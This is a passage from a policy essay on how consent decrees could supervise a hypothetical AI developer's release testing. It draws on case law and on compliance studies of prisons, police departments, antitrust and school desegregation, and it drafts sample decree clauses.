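| Automatic tightening, as with Meta's ads | Nobody, once the parties have signed | Covers only what they measured |

Ardley's decree could combine these in one more hypothetical clause:

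> Clause D. The parties expect Ardley to replace Wren's models several times a year, and expect later models to have new abilities. Neither expectation excuses Ardley from a duty or prevents the state from seeking a change. The parties may amend the release test and Schedule 1 in writing, and an amendment takes effect 14 days after they file it unless the court objects. If the monitor reports that Wren endangers minors in a way the test does not measure, the state may propose a new test and limit. Ardley shall apply them to any model it has not yet released, unless the court rejects them.

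Filing the amendments with the court meets the requirement that an order contain its own terms. The clause lists what can change because general wording about a decree's purposes may not be enough, as the Memphis firefighters' case showed.

Ardley would dislike the last sentence most, since it lets the state's proposal take effect before a judge has approved it. Ardley might still sign because the proposal can concern only dangers to minors, the subject of the original complaint, and can never force Ardley to withdraw a model that people already use. If the state had to wait for a ruling, Ardley would benefit from every month of delay, as it would from a vacancy in the monitor's post.

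### When supervision ends

Most decrees against companies end on a date the parties chose. In 1979 the Justice Department stopped writing antitrust decrees without an expiry date, and in 2018 it began a campaign to end nearly 1,300 old ones. Decrees that reform public institutions often have no fixed end, so the rules for ending one come mainly from the law on school and prison decrees.

A 1972 decree required Oklahoma City, which had run separate schools for Black and white children, to integrate its schools by busing. The judge stopped active supervision in 1977. In 1984 the school board sent its younger pupils back to neighborhood schools, which left about half of the 64 elementary schools either more than 90% Black or more than 90% non-Black. Black families asked the court to enforce the decree. In *Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that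 such decrees are not meant to last forever, and that a judge should end one if the board has complied in good faith for a reasonable time and has removed the traces of past segregation as far as practicable.

In *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992), about the schools of DeKalb County, Georgia, the Supreme Court let a judge end supervision in parts. The county had met its duties in areas such as where pupils went to school, but not yet in how it assigned teachers. The judge could release it from the duties it had met, after asking whether court control of those areas was still needed to fix the others and whether the county had shown good faith toward the whole decree.

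Ending the decree in parts could suit Ardley. If its age checks went several years without a serious error, the judge could end the duty to report on them and keep the release test. But he would have to ask whether one safeguard was making up for weakness in another, since a low refusal rate does little harm while age checks keep most children out.

The test in *Dowell* fits a developer less well. A school district that has redrawn its boundaries and changed its practices can show that the old wrong is gone, but Ardley's next model could bring the old fault back. *Horne*'s question of whether the remedy is durable is more useful, if the remedy means Ardley's process for making models. The judge could ask whether, over the past two years, Ardley's own tests had caught every serious fault before the monitor did, including faults in at least one model with a new architecture. A company that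 could not find its own faults would stay under supervision, even if its latest model was safe.

Congress chose a much harsher rule for orders about prisons. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, a prison system can ask a federal court to end an order about prison conditions two years after the court issued it, and again a year after each refusal. The judge must end the order unless he finds in writing that it remains necessary to correct a "current and ongoing" violation of federal rights, and that it is the narrowest and least intrusive way to correct it. If he has not ruled within 30 days of the request, or 90 if he extends the period, the order is suspended until he does. Court supervision of prisons shrank afterward.

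The rule protects prisons from orders that are no longer needed, but it may also end an order sooner because the order is working, since a prison that obeys has no current violation. No such rule covers AI developers. If Congress wrote one, a developer that released a new model every four months could ask the court to end the decree after six models, and the plaintiff would have to prove that the newest model was breaking the law at that moment.

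### Plaintiffs who change sides

Everything so far assumes that the plaintiff still wants the decree. The FTC changed its mind about its order against Rytr within about a year. The commission had approved the order by three votes to two. According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*, this was the only one of five AI cases in the same campaign that divided the commission. In December 2025, the commission's only two members, both Republicans, set the order aside. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against it and was now chairman.

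The FTC's rules let it reopen an order on its own initiative whenever it believes the public interest requires it. It has to give the company 30 days to object, a right that Rytr waived, but it doesn't need a judge's approval. Mintz called it uncommon for the commission to reopen an order without a request from the company. Reopening Rytr's order was the agency's first use of the AI Action Plan's instruction to review its old orders.

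The commission had a reasonable argument on the merits, because its complaint alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had posted a false one. The ban would have applied to later models, since it covered any AI service for writing reviews that Rytr might offer, but the violation behind it was weak. A plaintiff who wants a decree to survive a change of leadership should plead harm that has already happened. The states suing OpenAI have done this, and a later attorney general would find it hard to deny that the attack on Hugging Face occurred.

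A new government can back out of a decree before a judge signs it, as happened in two police reform cases. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Justice Department agreed on decrees with Minneapolis, where a police officer had murdered George Floyd, and Louisville, where officers had killed Breonna Taylor. In May 2025 the department, under President Trump, moved to dismiss both cases. In its announcement, *The U.S. Department of Justice's Civil Rights Division Dismisses Biden-Era Police Investigations*, the department accused its predecessors of flawed methods and incomplete data.

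Judge Paul Magnuson dismissed the Minneapolis case within a week and barred the government from bringing the same claims again (The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Federal judge signs off on Trump administration's move* (2025)). Audacy's *Federal judge dismisses consent decree between U.S. Justice Department and Minneapolis* reported that he had "grave misgivings" about whether the decree would serve the public interest. Judge Benjamin Beaton later dismissed the Louisville case.

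Baltimore had signed a similar agreement with the department shortly before President Trump's first term. When the new leadership asked for 90 more days to reconsider, Judge James Bredar refused and entered the decree in April 2017. The decree then bound the department like any other party. A decree is therefore most vulnerable between signing and entry, and an attorney general who expects to lose an election should not let that period last for months.

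Entry of the decree gives only partial protection. A plaintiff that has lost interest can ignore the monitor's reports, and nobody can force it to ask for contempt. It can also join the company in asking for weaker terms, as happened with the ban on information services in the AT&T decree. In 1990 an appeals court held that, because neither AT&T nor the Justice Department opposed lifting the ban, Greene should lift it unless that was against the public interest. Newspaper publishers objected strongly but were not parties. Greene lifted the ban in 1991, although he doubted that doing so was wise.

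### Who else could defend a decree

Having more than one plaintiff is probably the best protection. Minneapolis remained under a separate decree that the Minnesota Department of Human Rights had obtained in state court. The department's commissioner, Rebecca Lucero, said it "isn't going anywhere" (The Marshall Project, 2025). In 2008, a group of states won an extension of Microsoft's decree even though the Justice Department did not join their request. If the states suing OpenAI signed one agreement that any of them could enforce in full, OpenAI would face possible enforcement until every one of them lost interest.

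A decree in state court is also beyond the direct reach of the White House, which can tell the Justice Department to drop a case but cannot tell Oregon to drop one. The federal government can still apply indirect pressure. An executive order of December 2025 sought to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous AI laws" unless they agreed not to enforce them. The fund had an estimated $21 billion left. An administration could try the same tactic against a settlement it disliked, though the order was about laws rather than decrees. State attorneys general also change, since most states elect them.

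Other people can ask to join the case as intervenors, either to defend a decree or to attack it. Two associations of wholesale grocers intervened in 1930 to defend the meatpackers' decree, and they appealed alongside the government and won. A court had earlier suspended the same decree, from 1925 to 1929, at the request of a California fruit-canning cooperative that wanted to keep selling to Armour. In *Horne*, Arizona's legislative leaders intervened to end an order that their governor supported.

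In federal court, intervenors who continue a case after the plaintiff has given up need their own legal injury, which a concerned child-safety group may not have. Ardley's decree could address this by making such a group a party from the start, with the right to see the monitor's reports, be heard on any proposed change and ask for enforcement. Ardley would resist, because a group that doesn't have to protect a budget or win an election is harder to bargain with than a state.

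A weaker fallback is for the defendant to keep the promises voluntarily. Police1 reported that Louisville adopted its own plan and hired a monitor. The mayor of Minneapolis ordered the city to carry out the abandoned federal terms where they did not conflict with the state's decree, but the City of Minneapolis' *Department of Justice consent decree* (2025) notes that a later mayor can rescind the order.

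### Binding the next official

The people who abandoned these decrees could say that they had won an election and should not be bound by their predecessors' policies. Law professors Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod made the general argument in *Democracy by Decree* (2003). They wrote that officials who are sued "frequently win by losing", because a decree can give them money or policies that they could not get from voters or legislators. The majority in *Horne* quoted them, and thought that some Arizona officials had welcomed the court's order for that reason. It also quoted Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote that "Tomorrow's officeholder may conclude that today's is wrong". According to City Journal, three of the decrees that New York's mayors inherited were more than 30 years old.

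Supporters reply that these decrees protect people whom elections serve badly, such as prisoners, who mostly cannot vote, and children. Elected representatives also made the law that the decree enforces. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Horne*, denied that the orders there managed the schools' daily work. In *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), which the *Horne* majority relied on, the justices unanimously let a court enforce a decree in which Texas had promised better medical care for poor children. They also told judges to hand back control promptly once a state had met the decree's aims. A flexible rule on modification answers much of the objection, because later officials can have an old decree changed if they give a good reason.

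The objection is much weaker for a decree against a company. Ardley has no voters, and nobody thinks it undemocratic when a chief executive signs a ten-year lease that binds the next one. Its shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike the terms. The decision in *Horne* also rested in large part on concern for the independence of state governments, which does not arise when a state court supervises a private firm.

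In return for a decree, the state usually releases its claims, so a later attorney general who thinks the terms are too weak cannot sue over the same conduct. A decree may also set policy for people who had no say in it. If a Florida judge approved limits on every model that OpenAI develops, the limits would affect users in other states, who cannot vote in Florida.

A large developer might welcome a decree that matched what it already did, because it could then tell legislators that a judge was dealing with the problem. The decree would not exempt the developer from a later statute, but lawmakers might take longer to pass one.

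## How often compliance has eroded in prisons, police departments and antitrust

A decree protects the public only if the defendant obeys it and, ideally, keeps its new practices after court supervision ends. Older decrees are the best available guide to how an AI developer might behave under one. Their results are mixed, and nobody knows what share succeeded.

"Erosion" can mean three things. Some defendants never carry out a duty. Others comply for a while and then slip while the court is still supervising them. Others satisfy the court, are freed from supervision and later lose what they had gained. For Ardley, that would mean never building the release test, passing it with Wren 5 but failing it with Wren 7, or dropping it the year after the decree ended. A duty that is never met may need a tougher judge or a more realistic order. A slip under supervision calls for faster measurement.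 A loss after supervision suggests that it ended too early or that nothing replaced it.

### Why no study gives a single rate

Defendants under decrees are not a random sample. A jail usually comes under a decree because it is unusually violent, so finding that it is more violent than other jails is weak evidence about the decree's effect. The law professor Margo Schlanger, in *Civil Rights Injunctions Over Time* (2006), noted that the research is also skewed, because most orders come from settlements that leave no published opinion and scholars mostly write about unusually large and bitter lawsuits. She called this the "problem of the worst case", borrowing an earlier writer's phrase.

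Another difficulty is that defendants usually supply their own compliance figures. New York's police have had a court-appointed monitor since a judge ruled in 2013 that their street stops were unconstitutional. In the first half of 2025, the department's supervisors reviewed officers' stops and found only 1% unlawful. Auditors working for the NYPD Monitor (2026) found that 11% of the same stops were unlawful.

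Few researchers have had a comparison group, so when complaints fall after a decree, it is often unclear whether the decree caused the drop or complaints were falling everywhere. According to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news organization, the Justice Department had not studied the lasting effect of its police decrees when reporters looked into the question.

### Prisons and jails

Schlanger found a way around the worst cases. Every few years from 1983 to 2006, the Justice Department's statisticians asked nearly every state prison and local jail in the country whether it was under a court order. Schlanger (2017), in *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Approaches 20*, calculated the share of inmates living in places that said yes:

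| | Early 1980s | Mid-1990s | About 2000 | 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local jails | 51% | 46% | 32% | 20% |
| State prisons | 43% | 40% | 40% | 22% |

Schlanger showed that court supervision of prisons held roughly steady until 1996, when the Prison Litigation Reform Act made orders easier to end. Many scholars had believed it was already fading in the 1980s. She tested other explanations for the decline, such as more conservative judges and less money for prisoners' lawyers, and concluded that the Act was the most likely cause.

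The prison figure for 2000 is misleading because a few large states obscure the change in the others. In her 2006 article, which counted facilities slightly differently, the share of prisoners under court orders in the median state fell from 31% in 1995 to 8% in 2000. A national average can look stable while most of the states in it change, which is a good reason to report an AI developer's results model by model.

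The figures measure only court supervision, so they do not show whether a jail that left court control in 1998 was safe. Statisticians later dropped the census question about court orders, so nobody has comparable figures for the years since.

Researchers have only case studies of what happened inside the institutions. In *After Decision* (1977), M. Kay Harris and Dudley Spiller followed four early court orders, covering Arkansas's prisons and jails in Louisiana and Baltimore. Noncompliance was a serious problem in all four because officials were unwilling or unable to do what the judge had ordered. Arizona's juvenile prisons were under federal oversight from 2004 to 2007, and a later study found that after oversight ended they had slipped in suicide prevention and education, two areas the reform had concentrated on.

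### Rikers Island

New York City never met the central duties of the consent judgment it signed in October 2015. The city signed it to settle the sixth class action over guards' violence in its jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. The judgment had 25 sections and hundreds of provisions. The court's monitor later filed more than 50 reports and made more than 700 recommendations. Between August 2020 and June 2022 the city agreed to four more orders, each meant to fix the failures of the earlier ones.

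The violence got worse. The figures come from Judge Laura Taylor Swain's *Opinion and Order on Motion for Contempt* (2024):

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of force by staff | 4,652 | 8,184 | 7,005 | 6,784 |
| Stabbings and slashings | 159 | 420 | 468 | No reliable count |

The rate of force rose from 3.96 per 100 people in custody in 2016 to 9.33 in 2023. The average monthly rate never fell below its level when the judgment began.

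The city did not dispute most of these facts but offered reasons for them. It had adopted a formal definition of force only in September 2017, more cameras were recording incidents, and a change in the bail law meant that a larger share of its detainees faced charges of violence. Swain found no evidence that any of this explained the increase. An AI developer could similarly argue that graders now use a broader definition of a harmful answer, filters detect more, and users ask harder questions. Each could be true, but the monitor could use Ardley's stored copy of Wren 4 to check, whereas nobody could recreate the jails of 2016 for comparison.

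The 2023 figures were unreliable because in January the jails told staff they no longer had to report certain violent incidents. Reported stabbings and slashings fell by 49% from January to February, although security had not changed. A judge who saw only the totals might have thought the decree had begun to work.

Compliance at Rikers also improved and then declined. The monitor rated the jails' use-of-force investigations as partly compliant in several reports from 2020 to 2022. A new commissioner then dismissed the head of investigations, and the replacement appears to have encouraged staff to be more lenient with colleagues. By 2023 the monitor was reporting that the jails had lost their earlier progress. Staff discipline also fell from partial compliance in 2022 back to noncompliance. Both improvements had depended on particular managers, and monitoring did not preserve them.

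In March 2023 the judge declined to hold the city in contempt over one duty, partly because she thought it would distract the city from its newest plan. In July the monitor reported that the city had made no substantial progress on that plan. The judge held the city in contempt of 18 provisions in November 2024, nine years after the judgment. An AI developer that replaced its main model every four months would have released 27 models in those nine years.

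Swain then created the post of remediation manager, explaining the decision in *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager* (2025). In January 2026 she appointed Nicholas Deml, whose first day was 30 March, according to the New York political magazine City & State (2026). In *The Remediation Action Plan* (2026), the Remediation Management Team counted 130 fires and 2,978 fights from January to May, or about 20 fights a day. Deml expects compliance to take years. He must return control to the city one area at a time, as the jails reach and sustain each goal.

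The monitor had warned in December 2021 that many of the duties were "simply unattainable". The jails could not reliably staff their posts or supervise their officers, and the monitor judged that hundreds of further requirements only overwhelmed them. Nobody can test what a shorter decree would have achieved, but the monitor's judgment supports writing a few results into Ardley's decree instead of a long list of safeguards. It also supports checking early that the company can do the basic work, such as getting consistent grades when it runs the same test twice.

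Rikers is not a typical case. Ardley's task is far smaller than running jails for thousands of people, and it could stop offering Wren to minors, while a city cannot close its jails overnight. Still, the city had agreed to every order it failed to meet, so a defendant's agreement to an order is weak evidence that it will comply.

### Police departments

Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue police departments that show a "pattern or practice" of breaking the law, and most cities have settled. According to Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, the department investigated 42 police forces between 1994 and 2008 and pursued formal reform in 24. Eleven of the 24 reached "substantial compliance", which usually means meeting 95% of the terms for two years. Those that got there took a long time:

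| City | Supervision | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | April 2002 to April 2007 | 5 years |
| Pittsburgh | April 1997 to September 2002 | 5 years 5 months |
| Washington, D.C. | June 2001 to June 2008 | 7 years |
| Los Angeles | 2001 to 2013 | About 12 years |
| Seattle | 2012 to 2025 | About 13 years |

Oakland's police department was still under court supervision after more than twenty years (see the section on monitors). How long supervision lasts depends as much on the judge and monitor as on the police, since a strict monitor takes longer to satisfy.

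Pittsburgh was the first city to sign such a decree, and researchers studied it twice. Davis, Henderson and Ortiz (2005), in *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?*, examined the year or so after the court lifted most of the decree in 2002. They interviewed commanders and community leaders, surveyed more than 100 officers, observed inspections and management meetings, and polled 400 residents of one district, as they had done before the decree ended. They found the reforms still in place. Supervisors still logged in each day to a computer system that flagged officers with unusual numbers of complaints or uses of force, and the department had added new categories to it. A police inspection team still did the quarterly checks the monitor had started, although budget cuts had forced the city to lay off more than 100 officers.

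Chanin, a professor of public affairs, followed the city for another decade. Citizens made an average of 556 misconduct allegations a year under the decree and 822 a year in the six years after it. Officers used force about 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005 and 1,427 times a year from 2006 to 2012, an increase of 38%, although crime was falling. Formal discipline of officers declined. After a dispute over police records, the mayor replaced five of the seven members of the independent board that reviewed complaints.

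The two accounts are compatible because the decline appeared mainly after the first study ended. The police chief who carried out the reforms left in January 2006, more than three years after the court released the department, and his successors had other priorities. Davis and colleagues had found that many officers resented the changes. Chanin could not prove that the change of chief caused the decline, but his figures show that one good year after release is weak evidence that a reform will last.

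Cincinnati kept its gains. Its officers' use of force fell by 46% from 2002 to 2012, while crime stayed roughly level. The city's complaint authority investigated 56 allegations of excessive force in 2012, 36% fewer than in 2006, the last full year of supervision. The number fell even though people could by then complain by phone or email, and anonymously. Unlike the other two cities in the study, Cincinnati had also signed a separate agreement with community groups and the police union, which changed how officers dealt with crime and neighborhoods as well as how they used force.

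Washington's results are hard to interpret. Allegations of misconduct averaged 563 a year from 2001 to 2007 and reached 1,259 in 2009, the first full year after supervision ended. But lawsuits over force kept declining, as did the city's payments to settle them. Recorded uses of force rose 162% between 2005 and 2007, while the department was still under supervision, and then dropped sharply. The monitor nevertheless praised the department in June 2008 as a model for others, so a department can meet the terms of an agreement while the conduct it was meant to correct appears to be getting worse.

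Chanin's sample was small and probably skewed toward departments with better results. He approached all 11 departments that had reached compliance, but only these three could or would share their figures. He did not claim to have shown cause and effect. A press investigation summarized by PublicSource found that use of force had increased at five of ten departments during or after federal oversight, and that six others lacked enough data to judge.

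Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall, in *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), counted federal civil-rights suits against 23 police departments that had come under decrees. Suits were roughly a quarter to a third less common once a decree was in force. The number of suits depends partly on lawyers and on what people know about their rights, so it is an imperfect measure of what officers do.

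Li Sian Goh's *Going Local* (2020) measured killings by police, which are harder to hide. It found that agreements overseen by a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer killings, and it found no such drop after federal investigations alone. This is some of the best evidence that outside supervision changes results, though police killings are rare in any one city and cities with monitors may differ from the rest in other ways.

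Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer's *Policing the Police* (2020) examines how crime changed after the Justice Department opened an investigation into a police department, which comes before any decree. In most cities crime fell slightly. In five cities where the investigation followed a notorious incident, including Baltimore, Chicago and Cincinnati, the paper estimates almost 900 additional murders over two years. The likeliest reason is that officers there abruptly reduced their contact with the public. Cincinnati, the best example of lasting reform, is thus also one of the cities where crime rose after the investigation began. An AI developer under pressure could retreat in a similar way, with a model that refuses teenagers who ask for help, so a decree should measure those refusals too.

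PORAC (2026), a California police association with a stake in the matter, argues that compliance means "simply checking boxes" and that few settlements require anyone to measure the effects of the changes they impose. Chanin, who has no such stake, also found that monitors mostly assess procedures, and he urged them to set and report goals for results.

### Antitrust: promised conduct and sold businesses

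Antitrust decrees generally require a company either to behave in a certain way for years or to sell part of its business. The second remedy, called divestiture, leaves much less to supervise afterward.

Live Nation, the concert promoter, and Ticketmaster, the ticket seller, merged in 2010 under a ten-year decree. The companies had to sell one ticketing business and license their software to a rival. They also promised not to punish concert venues that chose a different ticket seller, for example by withholding popular tours. In December 2019, months before the decree was due to expire, the Justice Department said Live Nation had repeatedly broken that promise. The two sides agreed to extend the decree by five and a half years, add an independent monitor and set a penalty of $1 million for each violation. In May 2024 the department and a large group of states sued to separate the two companies.

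Live Nation's original decree ran for more than nine years before it had an independent monitor. The company's promise not to retaliate was also hard to police, because the venues best placed to report a breach depended on Live Nation for concerts. Businesses that rely on an AI developer's models would be in the same position.

The Federal Trade Commission published a broader comparison in 2017, *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012*. Its staff reviewed 89 merger orders and studied 50 of them closely by interviewing buyers, competitors and customers. They counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or soon returned to it. Every sale of a complete, working business succeeded. When the merging companies sold only selected assets, such as a factory or a brand, about 70% of the sales succeeded. The rate was probably lower because the buyer had to build the rest of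 the business itself.

The agency evaluated its own orders, which concerned mergers, not misconduct. The gap between the two types is still informative because the same staff applied the same test to both. Complete changes did better than partial ones that depended on further effort.

### What happened to schools after release

The best measurement of what happens after court supervision ends comes from schools. In *Brown Fades* (2012), Sean Reardon and colleagues studied more than 200 medium-sized and large school districts that courts released from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. They compared each district's racial segregation before and after release with the trend in districts still under court order. Most studies of police and prisons lack such a comparison group.

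After courts released school districts from desegregation orders, segregation rose gradually relative to districts still under supervision. The increase was larger in the South, in elementary schools, and in districts where segregation had been low just before release, so the places where the orders had worked best tended to resegregate the most. This was not necessarily illegal, because the Oklahoma City ruling allowed released districts to return to neighborhood schools.

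The table sets the main findings side by side.

| Field | Measure | Finding | Type of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons and jails (Schlanger) | Share of jail inmates under court orders | Fell from 51% in 1983 to 20% in 2006 | None directly, since it measures supervision |
| Rikers Island (Swain) | Uses of force per 100 people in custody | Rose from 3.96 to 9.33 between 2016 and 2023 | Duties never met |
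| Rikers Island (Swain) | Monitor's rating of investigations | Partial compliance, then none | Slip under supervision |
| Pittsburgh police (Chanin) | Uses of force a year | 38% higher in 2006–2012 than in 2003–2005 | Loss after release |
| Cincinnati police (Chanin) | Uses of force a year | 46% lower in 2012 than in 2002 | None found |
| 23 police departments (Powell and colleagues) | Civil-rights suits | Roughly a quarter to a third fewer | Not measured |
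| Live Nation | Promise not to retaliate against venues | Justice Department alleged repeated breaches | Slip under supervision, or a duty never met |
| Mergers (FTC staff) | Competition after a sale | All complete businesses succeeded, about 70% of partial sales | Not measured |
| Schools (Reardon and colleagues) | Racial segregation | Rose gradually compared with districts under orders | Loss after release |

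### Which features went with lasting compliance

The evidence is firmest for outside data. New York's supervisors missed about ten of every eleven unlawful stops that the auditors found, and the Rikers figures improved immediately when staff stopped reporting. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, described in the section on monitors, shows that independent checking can also change conduct. Nobody has tested whether publishing outside figures after a decree ends makes its gains last. The best hint is the contrast between Cincinnati, whose complaint authority kept reporting, and Pittsburgh, whose mayor removed most of the review board.

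The evidence for structural change is good in antitrust and weak elsewhere. Pittsburgh's police had built new systems into their daily work that were still running a year after release from the decree, yet their use of force later increased under new leaders. Software that flags problem officers has no effect unless managers act on its warnings. Ardley's release test would likewise continue to produce results after the decree ended, but a new chief executive could ignore them. The closest equivalent to selling a complete business would be to put a safeguard permanently outside Ardley's control, for instance by having a separate company run the age checks under a long contract. That is an inference from mergers, and no AI developer has tried it under a court order.

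Measurable terms make a breach easier to prove, as the section on enforcement showed, but they do not guarantee good results. Washington met its terms after police use of force had risen steeply for two years. Meta met every target for housing ads in the periods with published results, and those targets measured outcomes rather than paperwork. This suggests that the choice of what to measure matters more than precision, but the evidence is a few cases with no comparison group.

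There is almost no evidence that staged release works, although lawyers and judges favor it. In Pittsburgh, the court released the police from the decree in 2002 but not the office that investigated complaints, and the remediation manager at Rikers is to return control in stages. Nobody has compared departments released in parts with departments released all at once. The practical argument for staged release is that if results worsen after the court ends one duty, the judge can still enforce the others.

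Leadership mattered in both Pittsburgh and Rikers, where results worsened after new leaders arrived. A decree cannot choose a company's chief executive, but it can require an extra review when the leadership changes.

### How long a decree should last

The two-year rule for police departments is a poor fit for an AI developer, because good results from past models are weak evidence about the next one. The number of models that have passed therefore matters more than the number of years.

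Suppose each new main model has the same hidden chance, p, of being seriously unsafe, and that the tests would reveal it. The chance that n models in a row are all safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. After an unbroken run of n safe models, the highest value of p that the judge cannot rule out with 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Length of supervision | One main model a year | Three main models a year |
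|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% (2 models) | 39% (6 models) |
| 5 years | 45% (5 models) | 18% (15 models) |
| 10 years | 26% (10 models) | 10% (30 models) |

If Ardley put out one model a year, the two-year rule would release it after two successes, which could easily happen even if most of its models were unsafe. Ten years of successes would still be consistent with a one-in-four failure rate. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because a model with a new architecture or new abilities may be riskier than the ones that passed. These figures are not the probability that the next model will fail, because a judge would also have other evidence, such as how close each model came to the limit and whether Ardley found its own faults first.

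A very long decree has costs too, as Oakland's shows. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum number of years and a minimum number of models, and then to continue a lighter form of supervision:

> Clause E. Full supervision lasts until at least five years have elapsed and six new main models in a row, including one with a new architecture, have passed the release test at the first attempt. For four years after that, the monitor shall test each new main model and publish its failure rate, and Clauses A and B remain in force. If a model fails, or the monitor finds that Ardley has weakened its own testing, the state may ask the court to restore full supervision.

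The numbers are hypothetical. A "main model" would have to be one that Ardley had retrained from scratch or built on a new architecture. Otherwise, the company could collect six passes from trivial updates. With one main model a year, full supervision would last six years and the whole decree would last ten, as long as Meta's judgment on teenage users. With three a year, the monitor would see at least 15 models before the lighter stage began.

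The four-year second stage is based mainly on Pittsburgh, where the chief left more than three years after release, and on the gradual change in the school districts. Both suggest that a check in the first year would miss most of the decline. If Ardley kept its standards, the lighter stage would require little more than a few tests a year. If it did not, the state could return to the same judge with published figures, instead of starting a new lawsuit about a model that Ardley might retire before the trial.
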